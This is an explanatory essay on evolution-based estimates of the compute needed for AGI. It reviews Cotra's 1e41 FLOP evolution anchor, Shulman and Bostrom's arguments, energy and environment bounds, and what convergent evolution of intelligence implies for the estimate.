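# Convergent evolution of intelligence and evolution-based estimates of the compute needed for AGI

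## Evolution as a search for intelligence, and why repeated origins matter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a computer system that can learn to do almost any task a human can do. There is no settled figure for how much computation it would take to create one. One family of estimates treats biological evolution as a very long search that produced general intelligence in the human brain. Researchers add up the computation used in that search and treat the total as a guide, usually a generous one, to what engineers would need. The best-known total, about 1e41 operations, covers every animal brain since the first neurons.

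However, some very distant relatives of humans are also clever. Crows and octopuses, for instance, separately evolved flexible learning and tool use from ancestors with much simpler nervous systems. Intelligence may therefore take far less searching than evolution did in total.

### Evolution as a search

A search here means any procedure that tries out variants, tests them and builds on the ones that do well. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection, which Boudry and Friederich restate in *The Selfish Machine?* as variation (individuals differ), differential fitness (some leave more offspring than others) and heredity (offspring take after their parents). None of these conditions requires DNA, so a computer program can meet them too. A genetic algorithm, for example, holds a population of candidate designs, scores each one, copies the high scorers with random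 changes, and repeats the process.

Each test of a variant is a fitness evaluation. In nature, an evaluation is one organism living and reproducing, or failing to, and in a computer it is one scored run. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that evaluations typically use the most compute of any part of an evolutionary algorithm, and that a test for intelligence would plausibly have to simulate a brain as it develops, learns and thinks. The compute needed for the search is then roughly the number of evaluations times the compute for each. For example, a billion candidates at 1e12 operations each would take 1e21 operations. Evolution-based estimates therefore use the computing that an animal's brain did during its life as a stand-in for the compute needed to test that animal.

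The word "search" should not suggest a goal. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, and intelligence only where it paid for itself.

A few terms recur throughout the subject.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | One floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers; the unit of total computation | Multiplying 3.1 by 2.7 takes 1 FLOP |
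| FLOP/s | Operations per second, a rate | Japan's K computer, the most powerful in the world when Shulman and Bostrom wrote, ran at about 1e16 FLOP/s |
| Order of magnitude | A factor of ten; 1e41 means 1 followed by 41 zeros | 1e38 is three orders of magnitude below 1e41, so a thousand times smaller |
| Training compute | The total FLOP that go into training an AI model | Twelve days of training (about 1e6 seconds) at 1e18 FLOP/s make 1e24 FLOP |
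| Convergent evolution | The separate evolution of a similar trait in lineages whose common ancestor lacked it | Flight in birds, bats and insects |
| Last common ancestor | The most recent population from which two lineages both descend | For humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago |

### The evolutionary argument for AI

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) made an early case for AI based on convergent evolution. He counted two major branches of the animal kingdom in which intelligence had arisen independently, the vertebrates and the molluscs, and added birds, whales and elephants as offshoots within the vertebrates. He argued that having several working examples should make engineers confident of matching them soon. He compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible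 long before people built heavier-than-air machines, and noted that a strong enough engine can lift even a badly shaped machine.

Moravec thought computers lacked the necessary computing power, and estimated that they had about a million times less than the human nervous system. That factor concerns the speed needed to run a mind like ours, whereas evolution-based estimates concern the compute needed to find its design.

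Moravec argued more generally that the effort of finding the best assembly of parts by trying combinations grows exponentially with the number of parts. If the search works in stages, with the product of each stage becoming a component of the next, the effort grows only linearly with the number of stages. For thirty parts with two options each, an exhaustive search covers about a billion combinations, while three stages of ten parts cover about 3,000 in total. Moravec thought that evolution had worked in stages, from atoms through proteins, cells and organs to whole animals. In a later version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec drew the general conclusion that if something has evolved naturally, designing its equal cannot be impossibly difficult.

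In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also remarked that most of evolution's two billion years had apparently passed at the lower levels of life, perhaps even before sexual reproduction evolved. If he was right, elapsed time is a poor measure of how much search it took to produce intelligence, and it makes more sense to start counting at the first neurons than at the first cells.

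The philosopher David Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises in *The Singularity* (2010): evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, then people can produce AI "before long", by which he meant within centuries. He defended the second premise by arguing that people have intelligence and foresight, which evolution lacks, so in principle they should produce human-level intelligence much faster.

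Chalmers also listed ways to resist the argument. A critic might say that evolution needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He answered by stating in the first premise that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the argument tidier but only moves the problem of luck into that premise. Someone who suspects that human intelligence was a freak accident can deny the premise, and the existence of humans does little to refute them.

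### Two versions of the argument

Neither Moravec nor Chalmers claimed that engineers would have to copy evolution's method. Shulman and Bostrom noticed that the argument changes a good deal depending on whether they do, and split it in two. Both versions start from the same pair of premises:

- Premise 1: Evolution produced human intelligence.
- Premise 2: If evolution managed this, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for a process of that kind to reach.

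The argument from problem difficulty goes on:

- Premise 3a: If producing human intelligence is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- Premise 4a: If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.
- Conclusion: Engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms takes a different route from premise 2:

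- Premise 3b: Before long, people will have computers fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much cumulative selection as the relevant part of natural history contained.
- Conclusion: Before long, genetic algorithms will give results comparable to some of evolution's, human-level intelligence among them.

Premise 3a rests on a comparison between engineers and natural selection. In his slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman writes that evolution had huge populations and many generations, whereas people have theory, planning and foresight but less time. He gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are hard for evolution but comparatively easy for a modern civilisation. On this view, what evolution achieved puts an upper bound on how difficult the same task is for engineers, and the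 actual difficulty should be well below it.

Shulman and Bostrom admit that confidence in engineers has to come from outside the evolutionary argument, and that a person with enough of it doesn't need the argument, because engineers that good could also solve problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

A person could accept premise 3a without knowing whether natural history involved 1e30 operations or 1e50, but premise 3b requires a figure because it compares the size of evolution's search with the speed of future computers. Shulman and Bostrom roughly estimated that a straightforward rerun of evolution would be far out of reach even after another century of Moore's law, the long-standing trend towards cheaper computing. The argument from evolutionary algorithms would therefore depend on how much computation a cleverly designed search could save, and they found no good basis for estimating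 that.

A figure of this kind later entered AI forecasting through Ajeya Cotra's report on timelines for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. One of her hypotheses, the evolution anchor, is that the computation needed to train such a system will "resemble the amount of computation performed in all animal brains" from the earliest animals with neurons to modern humans, as quoted in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022). The 1e41 total is her estimate of that amount. The hypothesis doesn't require anyone to rerun evolution. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains the reasoning: the brain is a proof of concept, so whatever amount of computation "trained" it can train a general intelligence.

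That reasoning depends on premise 2 as much as the two older arguments do. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possible worlds to explain what "non-hard" means. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare, no smooth path connects them, and only one life-bearing planet in 10^1000 produces human-level intelligence. In the Hard world, a faithful rerun of Earth's history would almost certainly fail to produce it, and the computation done on Earth would be far less than a reliable search requires.

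### Why a single origin is weak evidence

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not by itself show that it was likely to evolve, because observers can only find themselves where observers evolved. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with echolocation, the sonar of bats and dolphins. Suppose that echolocation evolves on either 1% or 100% of the planets that have observers, and that both theories seem equally likely at first. Finding it on Earth then makes the 100% theory a hundred times as likely as the 1% theory. Finding human-level intelligence on Earth produces no such update, because on either theory every evolved civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. This calculation assumes that people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers. A rival rule, the Self-Indication Assumption,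 favours theories on which many observers exist, and so favours easy intelligence from the start, almost whatever the biological record contains. Shulman and Bostrom grant that some will object to drawing so strong a conclusion on nearly a priori grounds, and those who object need another kind of evidence.

Other species can provide evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Human observers could not have existed unless neurons and large brains had evolved among their ancestors, so those innovations would appear in the record however improbable they were. The octopus is different, because humans could have come to exist on a planet where no mollusc was more intelligent than a clam. An ability that arose outside the human line is therefore the same kind of evidence as echolocation, since observers should not expect to see it if it were extraordinarily hard to evolve.

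The inference applies only to abilities that evolved more than once. Complex learning, memory and tool use did, but no other living species has human-level intelligence. Within those limits, Shulman and Bostrom treat convergence as significant evidence against theories that put an enormous obstacle between the first primitive nervous systems and brains like those of crows or elephants. It therefore supports premise 2 over that stretch of history.

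They did not carry it over into their estimate of computation, and it does not carry over automatically, because Premise 2 concerns how often a planet like Earth produces intelligence, while the evolution anchor concerns how much search that takes. An ability could appear on almost every planet with life and still require most of the computation done by brains over the planet's history each time. But lineages that reached similar abilities separately each did only part of the computing included in the total, which is a reason to suspect that the total overstates the computation needed. Does convergence show that a search much smaller than evolution's whole history would suffice, and if so, by how many orders of magnitude?

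## How the computation of all animal brains is estimated

The uncertainty in evolution's total computation partly determines how far repeated origins of intelligence can lower that total. Nobody can measure the total, so every published figure is a product of a few rough numbers, and the figures range from about 1e35 to 1e60 FLOP. Much of this range comes from disagreement about what to count, since different researchers have started from animals, neurons, sunlight or atoms.

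### Counting small animals

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) calculated the whole-history total of 1e41 by multiplying the time since the first neurons by the combined rate of computation of all the animals alive at a typical moment.

To estimate how long nervous systems have existed, she reasoned that they probably appeared around when animals split from other complex organisms, since virtually all animals have neurons. An online database of evolutionary splits dates that split to about 600 million years ago. At 3.15e7 seconds a year, that is 1.9e16 seconds, which she rounded to 1e16.

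For the computation at a typical moment, she used nematodes, a phylum of small worms. Estimates of the number alive today run from 1e20 to 1e22, and she took 1e21. She assumed that each worm performs 1e4 FLOP/s, noting that the much-studied nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons). That comes to a little over one operation per synapse per second. Her figure for the human brain, 1e15 FLOP/s, comes to between one and ten operations per second for each of its 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, so worms and people get roughly the same treatment. The product is:

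1e16 seconds × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s per animal = 1e41 FLOP

Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* compares Cotra's estimate with the compute used to train the language model GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2.1e25 FLOP. The worms in Cotra's estimate together perform 1e25 FLOP every second, so they would match GPT-4's training compute in about two seconds.

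Nematodes dominate the estimated total even though, on Cotra's figures, a human brain does 1e11 times as much computing as a nematode's nervous system, because nematodes outnumber people by slightly more than that. She calculated that seven billion humans at 1e15 FLOP/s perform 7e24 FLOP/s, a little less than the nematodes' 1e25. However, the human population was tiny for most of its history, while she thought the number of very small animals had probably stayed similar throughout. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at under ten million. Even if ten million people had been alive at every moment of the past million years, their brains would have done about 3e35 FLOP, or three millionths of the estimated total for evolutionary history.

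Cotra calls the nematode-sized animal in her sum the "average ancestor", which is a little misleading. Nematodes are not ancestors of humans, and the 1e21 animals alive at any moment came from all animal lineages. Animals that left no human descendants therefore performed most of the 1e41 FLOP.

She did not present 1e41 as a precise requirement, and she wrote that she had not investigated the inputs very thoroughly. To turn the figure into a forecast, she gave each input a range: the length of the period, the computation in a nematode, the size of the population, and how much more or less computation an AI architecture needs than a brain. She then multiplied the result by a distribution for how much computation training an AI might take relative to evolution. This distribution has a median of one, a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, and a left skew, so its longer tail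 runs towards small values. If evolution is the right comparison, an amount of computation equal to evolution's has about a 50% chance of being enough, and the probability falls slowly for smaller amounts. The width of the curve reflects uncertainty about both how much computation animal brains did and how much engineers would need.

Cotra considered moving the centre of the curve down because she thought engineers could improve on natural selection. She left it where it was, partly to keep the report simple and partly because 1e41 might be an undercount. That figure leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and for animals with very few neurons, simulating their DNA might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She called leaving the centre alone "an easy fudge" to make up for such omissions.

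She had two further reasons not to lower the evolution anchor by several orders of magnitude. First, doing so would put it below the median of about 1e38 FLOP for another of her hypotheses, in which engineers train a large neural network on tasks whose results take years to appear. That would be strange, because the evolution anchor assumes a less efficient training method. Second, she expected some machine-learning researchers to argue that AI needs far more computation than evolution used. She disagreed with them but wanted the curve to leave room for their view.

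### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate eight years earlier, starting from insects. About 1e19 insects are alive at any time. Many small species may have only a few thousand neurons, while ants have 250,000 and honeybees just under a million. Shulman and Bostrom used a deliberately high average of 1e5 neurons per insect, the number in a fruit fly, for a total of 1e24. They multiplied this by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (tiny crustaceans), which gave 1e25 neurons.

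The computing power needed to simulate one neuron depends on how faithful the simulation has to be. Very simple models need about 1,000 FLOP/s, while the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, needs 1.2 million FLOP/s. Models that also divide the neuron into many compartments need three to four orders of magnitude more than that. Models that describe whole groups of neurons at once could need two to three orders of magnitude less than the very simple ones.

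Shulman and Bostrom then asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate, in one year, a billion years of activity in all animal brains. The simulation would run a billion times faster than real time, so the required speed is the number of neurons (1e25) times the FLOP/s per neuron times 1e9. They gave a range of 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s.

This range cannot be compared directly with Cotra's 1e41, because hers is a total amount of computation and the range gives the speed a machine would need to finish the replay in one year. A year has about 3.15e7 seconds, so the range converts to a total of about 3e38 to 3e51 FLOP. The total does not depend on the replay taking one year, since a machine that took ten years could be ten times slower.

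The lower end also needs correcting. The table lists the inputs that Shulman and Bostrom state and the totals calculated from them, which they did not publish.

| Type of neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year replay (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons at once | 1 to 10 | 1e34 to 1e35 | 3e41 to 3e42 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 1e37 | 3e44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | about 1e6 | 1e40 | 3e47 |
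| Many compartments | about 1e9 to 1e10 | 1e43 to 1e44 | 3e50 to 3e51 |

The top of the range matches the published 1e44, but the bottom is 1e34, a thousand times higher than the published 1e31. Getting 1e31 would require assuming 0.001 operations per second per neuron, well below any value on their list. One possible explanation is that they subtracted the three orders of magnitude for grouped neurons twice.

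Correcting the error strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that rerunning evolution is out of reach. They estimated that ordinary computers had been improving by an order of magnitude about every 6.7 years, or roughly 15 orders of magnitude in a century. A century of progress from the 1e16 FLOP/s of the fastest machine of 2012 would just about reach 1e31 FLOP/s, but it would fall a thousandfold short of the corrected figure of 1e34.

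Cotra's total of 1e41 lies a few orders of magnitude above the bottom of the published range, but just below the bottom of the corrected one. Anyone who accepts Shulman and Bostrom's inputs should therefore regard it as a low estimate of the compute needed to simulate all those neurons.

Part of the gap comes from the animals they chose. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's 1e21 worms have about 3e23 neurons, about thirty times fewer than Shulman and Bostrom's 1e25. Her estimate of 1e4 FLOP/s per worm is equivalent to about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. Her estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for a human brain with 1e11 neurons is equivalent to 1e4 FLOP/s per neuron, which is higher because human neurons have many more synapses.

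These two rates allow a rough test of whether it was safe to leave insects out. If simulating an insect neuron takes between 33 and 1e4 FLOP/s, then simulating 1e24 of them takes between 3e25 and 1e28 FLOP/s, which is 3 to 1,000 times the figure for nematodes. If the typical insect has only 3,000 neurons, the range falls to between 0.1 and 30 times the nematode figure. Including insects might therefore add almost nothing to the whole-history total or raise it to as much as 1e44 FLOP.

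Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander's look back at Cotra's forecast, is more confident. Alexander writes that the anchor treats all animals other than nematodes as a rounding error, and that this checks out. It does for humans and other large animals over most of history, but it is unclear from the numbers whether it does for insects. He also gives the anchor as 1e45 FLOP, which is four orders of magnitude higher than the 1e41 in Cotra's report.

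Another way to estimate the total starts from the number of generations and the number of animals in each. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* gives 1e35 to 1e39 FLOP for the evolution of *Homo sapiens*, represented by 100,000 generations of a million individuals, and 1e39 to 1e43 FLOP for the evolution of mammals, represented by a million generations of a billion individuals. Dividing either total by the number of lives gives 1e24 to 1e28 FLOP per life. The low end of that range is Cotra's figure for a human brain over its first 32 years. The mammal estimate therefore includes 1e41 FLOP only because it assumes roughly a human brain's computation for every animal, in a population a trillion times smaller than that of the nematodes.

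### Counting energy and atoms

Computation takes energy, so the sunlight that reaches the Earth limits how much computation could ever have happened on it. The researcher Ege Erdil used this limit to put an upper bound on the total computation of all animal brains in history without counting any animals. He converted energy to computation using Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin.

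Ahuja and Schmidt set out his steps. The Earth receives about 4e24 joules from the Sun each year and radiates about as much back into space. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, erasing a bit takes at least 3e-23 joules, so a year's energy could pay for about 1e47 erasures. Erdil then made four deductions:

- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3, which removes two orders of magnitude.
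- One floating-point operation probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two to three.
- Real physical systems use far more energy than the theoretical minimum, which removes four to five.
- Most of the Earth's energy does not go into evolution, which removes two to three.

This left Erdil with about 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 FLOP over a billion years. His deductions add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude, so the same reasoning would allow totals from 1e43 to 1e46. He chose a value near the top of that range because he wanted an upper bound. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* he describes the figure as "sufficiently big to be safe", and argues that a loose bound is easier to justify than a tight one when nobody understands the underlying process well. Alexander also gave 1e45 as the figure for Cotra's anchor.

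Ahuja and Schmidt tried to lower the upper bound by replacing the theoretical minimum energy per operation with the energy a real organism uses. They assumed that a human gets more computation from a joule of energy than the average joule of sunlight produces, so the human rate would still give an upper bound. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the energy in the system by the energy used per operation, which it estimates in two ways. The caloric approach divides the energy in a person's daily food by the number of operations the brain performs in a day. The brain-energy approach counts only the energy the brain uses.

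| Conversion | Lower bound | Best guess | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | 6e35 | 6e41 | 6e46 |
| Human body (caloric approach) | 1.8e35 | 1.8e37 | 2e40 |
| Human brain | 1.7e36 | 8.7e37 | 6e40 |

Ahuja and Schmidt's figures, 2e40 and 6e40, are upper bounds. Their best guesses with the same two methods are about three orders of magnitude lower. They wrote the work over two months at about ten hours a week, and posted it during an online event for unfinished work with a warning that it might not be fully fact-checked.

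The human efficiency figures don't explain why these totals are so much lower than Erdil's. A person consumes about 100 watts in food, and the brain uses about 20 watts. At 1e15 FLOP/s, one operation then takes 1e-13 joules if the whole body's energy is counted and 2e-14 joules if only the brain's is. Erdil's deductions for temperature, erasures and inefficiency imply between 3e-15 and 3e-13 joules, so all three approaches roughly agree on the energy per operation.

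The estimates differ in the amount of energy assumed to be available for computing. A billion years of sunlight comes to 4e33 joules, which would power between 4e46 and 2e47 FLOP at the human brain's energy efficiency. That is more than a million times Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bounds, so those bounds require that less than a millionth of the sunlight went into computing, whereas Erdil allowed between a thousandth and a hundredth. The smaller share is more plausible for brains, because plants capture well under 1% of the sunlight, animals eat only part of what plants make, and most animals spend only a small part of their food energy on nervous tissue.

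The energy figures also provide a modest check on Cotra's estimate. At the human brain's energy use per operation, her 1e25 FLOP/s would require about 2e11 watts, or between one and two millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth. A nematode's nervous system may be less efficient than a human brain, but the available sunlight would allow for much lower efficiency. Her total is therefore physically possible, although this doesn't show that it is right.

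The highest estimate, 1e60 FLOP, comes from counting atoms. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*, by the blogger Meandering Moose, argues that Cotra's total may be far too low because natural selection acts on whole organisms and their DNA, not just their neurons. A true upper bound would then have to include simulating living things molecule by molecule. The calculation multiplies 1e10 people by 1e28 atoms each, then by a million to cover other life and the environment, and assumes one operation per atom per second for 1e16 seconds.

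Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the factor of a million has no particular justification, and that one operation per atom per second is almost certainly too little, because atoms interact and the compute needed grows faster than their number. The simulation could therefore need even more compute than the 1e60 estimate. But it would copy an animal's chemistry, most of which has nothing to do with how the animal thinks. Shulman and Bostrom had already considered a simulation with complete microphysical accuracy. They called its requirements "utterly infeasible" and added that the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be one that mimics nature as closely as possible. The 1e60 figure is a reason to be careful with the phrase "upper bound", but it is a poor estimate of how much search it took to find intelligence.

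### The missing environment

A less extreme objection is that neurons are the right thing to count, but a simulation must also compute what they respond to. Sempere uses the example of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. To train it, a computer has to keep track of the board as well as run the program. The equivalent of the board for evolution was the weather, the terrain, the food and all the other animals, which already existed and didn't have to be simulated.

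His post gives two reference points for the compute needed to simulate a world. The video game Minecraft needs a computer that can perform about 5e11 FLOP/s. For more detailed simulation, a £1.2 billion supercomputer built to simulate the atmosphere runs at 6e16 FLOP/s, and its simulations leave out everything below the atmosphere.

Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running Minecraft's hardware for a billion years would take about 5e27 FLOP. For weather, they used the Earth Simulator, an older Japanese machine with a peak speed of 4.1e13 FLOP/s, which would perform about 4e29 FLOP over the same period. This is an overestimate, since the machine took only 1,518 seconds to simulate a day of the Earth's atmosphere and so wouldn't need to run for the full billion years. Both figures are negligible next to 1e41. Even Sempere's much larger weather computer, running for 1e16 seconds, would add only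 6e32 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of the total.

Simulating the environment takes relatively little compute because all the animals share one world. That world could be far more detailed than a weather model before it needed compute comparable to that of the brains. The Earth's surface covers about 5e14 square metres, so using as much compute for the environment as for all the brains, 1e25 FLOP/s, would provide 2e10 FLOP/s per square metre, enough for one computer capable of running Minecraft on every 25 square metres.

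The compute needed could grow much faster if each animal needs its own view of the world. What an animal sees and hears depends on where it is and which way it faces, so the simulation would have to compute this separately for each animal. Suppose that 1e10 large animals are alive at a time and that convincing sights and sounds take 1e15 FLOP/s per animal, as much as Cotra assumes for a human brain. Together they would take 1e25 FLOP/s and double the whole-history total. With Minecraft-quality surroundings, the same animals would need only 5e21 FLOP/s, which is negligible again. Supplying every nematode with Minecraft would take 5e32 FLOP/s, or about 5e48 FLOP over the whole period. This last case seems unrealistic, because a worm with 302 neurons has no use for most of what a video game computes.

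Sempere reports a scale, from a conversation with the forecaster Misha Yagudin, for judging how much it matters to leave the environment out of the estimate. If simulating the environment would add 10% to the computation, the omission is within the model's precision. If it would take as much computation as the brains, the omission is a concern; at ten times as much it is a mistake, and at 1e10 times as much it is a disaster. By this scale, omitting a shared world is well within the model's precision, while omitting separate views for large animals could be a concern. Only a far more detailed world than either would make the omission a disaster.

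Nobody has established how detailed the world had to be for evolution to produce intelligence. Sempere proposed finding the least detailed world in which natural selection could still do so, then estimating the compute needed to simulate it. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours on the first step before giving up. One natural cut-off, the finest detail that human senses can detect, ignores microorganisms, which lack human senses but shaped human evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt also worried that a guess about the least detailed sufficient world would no longer be an estimate of what evolution did.

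Jennifer Lin raised a related difficulty that more compute would not solve. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise her review, rerunning evolution requires a complex environment, bodies and senses that connect brains to it, and a space of possible brain designs at least as rich as the one evolution explored. She thought the environment could account for a significant but unspecified part of the compute, though she did not expect it to delay progress. She was more worried about the space of designs. According to *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that includes something capable of general intelligence and that a computer can search efficiently. For instance, brains rewire themselves during life, and signals run through them in both directions. If a simulated search left out the designs that matter, it could find nothing whether it used 1e41 or 1e51 FLOP.

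This objection concerns whether 1e41 FLOP would be enough to repeat what evolution did, but it does not change the estimate of how much computing animal brains performed.

### Which inputs move the total most

The length of the period hardly affects the estimate. Cotra's source gives 600 million years and the other estimates use a billion, a difference of less than a factor of two. The size of the nematode population matters more, since it ranges from 1e20 to 1e22. Insects could add anywhere from almost nothing to three orders of magnitude.

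The compute needed to simulate neural activity matters far more, and accounts for all of Shulman and Bostrom's spread, which is ten orders of magnitude after the correction. The uncertainty is just as large for the human brain. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a report by Joe Carlsmith in which estimates of the brain's computing power range from 1e12 to 7e21 FLOP/s.

The top of Carlsmith's range matches the Landauer limit for a human brain, which is about 7e21 bit erasures a second. This figure is the brain's power use, 20 watts, divided by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at body temperature. Carlsmith discussed this method with the physicist David Wolpert, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) describes researchers as "basically clueless about how the brain's computation works". While that remains true, better counts of worms and insects will not much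 improve estimates of the computation done by all animal brains.

Some of this uncertainty is about the purpose of the estimate. A simulation that tracks every compartment of every neuron would need ten billion times as much compute as one that only reproduces what groups of neurons do. The simpler simulation is more relevant to estimating how much compute it takes to find intelligence, provided that it behaves the same way as the detailed one. This favors totals of around 1e41 to 1e44 over the far higher ones, but only weakly, because no one has shown that a model using one operation per neuron per second behaves the same way. Ahuja and Schmidt also doubt that FLOP is a natural unit for what evolution did.

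The biggest uncertainty, how much compute it takes to simulate a neuron, matters less for repeated origins of intelligence than for the total. If a neuron takes a thousand times more compute than Cotra assumed, the total rises a thousandfold, but so does the computation done in the ancestors of crows, octopuses or humans, and each lineage's share stays the same. Errors about which animals did the computing would change those shares. If worms and insects did most of it, a lineage of large-brained animals could reach intelligence while doing a minute fraction of the total, and counting the insects that Cotra left out would make that fraction even smaller.

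## Three ways to measure how much search evolution did

The evolution anchor's 1e41 FLOP measures evolution's search by how much computing animal brains did. Two other measures are the number of fitness evaluations, one for each organism that has lived, and the information, in bits, that selection has built into genomes. Repeated origins of intelligence affect these three quantities quite differently.

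The three measures can give different results for the same change in a nematode population. Suppose Cotra's 1e21 worms become ten times as numerous because food is more plentiful, while their genome stays the same. Their nervous systems now perform 1e26 FLOP/s instead of 1e25, and ten times as many worms live and die in each generation, but the genome contains the same amount of information. A million years of the larger population would add ten times as much to the whole-history total as a million years of the smaller one, even though the worms would be no better adapted at the end.

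The amount of neural computation per fitness evaluation also varies widely. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that 4e30 to 6e30 prokaryotes (bacteria and similar single cells) are alive today. Each is a fitness evaluation, but prokaryotes have no neurons and so add nothing to the 1e41 FLOP. A human brain performs about 1e24 FLOP in its first 32 years on Cotra's figures, and a nematode that lives for a year performs about 3e11. One human evaluation therefore includes about as much neural computation as three trillion nematode evaluations.

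### Counting fitness evaluations

The computer scientist Eric Baum very roughly estimated that between 1e30 and 1e40 creatures have existed on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom report that he used this figure to argue that evolution could not have searched the possible genomes by brute force. DNA has four letters, so 1e30 creatures could try every sequence of about 50 letters, and 1e40 creatures every sequence of about 66, while the human genome has roughly three billion letters.

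The bottom of Baum's range is too low if bacteria count as creatures, since more than 1e30 are alive now. A population of 5e30 replaced once a year for two billion years would total 1e40, the top of the range. Counting only animals gives a smaller number. Over 600 million years, 1e21 nematodes would give 6e29 evaluations at one generation a year, or about 5e31 at one generation every four days.

It is debatable whether the earlier evaluations matter. Engineers can run computers on electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells, so Shulman and Bostrom consider starting the count with nervous systems, as the AI researcher Shane Legg had proposed. Baum thought that some developments relevant to AI came before nervous systems. In his view, the way genomes are organised is a valuable representation for an evolutionary search because it affects which new designs a mutation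 can produce.

A bigger problem is that most of these evaluations had no direct effect on the human lineage. An evaluation changes which genes the next generation of the same species inherits. When a beetle starves, some beetle genes become slightly rarer, but the primate gene pool doesn't change. Apart from rare gene transfers between species, two lineages that have split must each evolve their own improvements, and they affect each other only as predators, prey, competitors or parasites.

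The search within a single lineage is therefore much smaller than the planet's total. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* uses 100,000 generations of a million individuals for *Homo sapiens*, which gives 1e11 evaluations, at least 19 orders of magnitude below Baum's count. The corresponding measure of computation is the branch cost, which includes only the brains in a successful lineage after it split from the others.

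The lineages that failed still matter to anyone who wants to repeat evolution's success reliably. If a thousand lineages had an equal chance of evolving some ability and only one did, an engineer copying the process should expect to need about a thousand attempts.

Evaluations also vary in how much they contribute. In *information geometry 16*, the mathematician John Baez shows that the square of the rate at which a population learns information equals the variance in fitness among its members. A population whose members all reproduce equally well therefore learns nothing, however large it is.

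### How fast selection can add information

Information here measures how far selection has narrowed the possibilities, and each bit halves them. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) gives the example of a species in which half the animals have blue eyes and half have brown. If selection leaves only blue eyes, the species has gained one bit.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura made an early estimate of the rate in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (Kimura, 1961). He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic make-up would arise by chance. If one animal in a thousand carries a useful gene variant and the variant spreads to the whole population, the gain is log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. For the variant to spread, animals without it must leave fewer descendants, and Kimura showed that the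 rate of gain is proportional to this loss of fitness. His value for the loss, 0.199 per generation, converts to about 0.29 bits per generation, so the spread in this example would take about 35 generations. He estimated that genomes had accumulated about 1e8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began.

A simpler argument starts from the number of offspring. In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines two parents who have 16 children on average. In a stable population, only two of them reproduce, so selection cuts 16 possibilities to two, which is 3 bits. Worden gives the general limit as log2(N/2) bits per generation for N offspring per pair, or one bit when N is four. This limit applies to the whole gene pool, and all traits share it, from the immune system to the brain. It does not depend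 on population size, so having ten times as many nematodes would not raise their limit.

A larger population does help in finding new variants. Worden considers an innovation that requires 40 bits of new design and raises fitness by 20%. The chance that a random individual has all 40 bits right is 2^-40, or about 1e-12, so he concludes that the innovation would have to evolve in steps. With ten steps of 4 bits, each worth 2% in fitness, each step needs about 130 generations to spread. The whole innovation takes about 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation.

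His premise suits mammals better than worms. Among 1e21 nematodes, about a billion would have the full combination by chance. The combination would still have to spread, which takes about 150 generations at a 20% advantage. In this example, even an enormous population therefore gains only about 0.26 bits per generation, well below one bit. A population ten times larger could find a combination only 3.3 bits longer by chance alone, because each extra bit doubles the number of individuals required.

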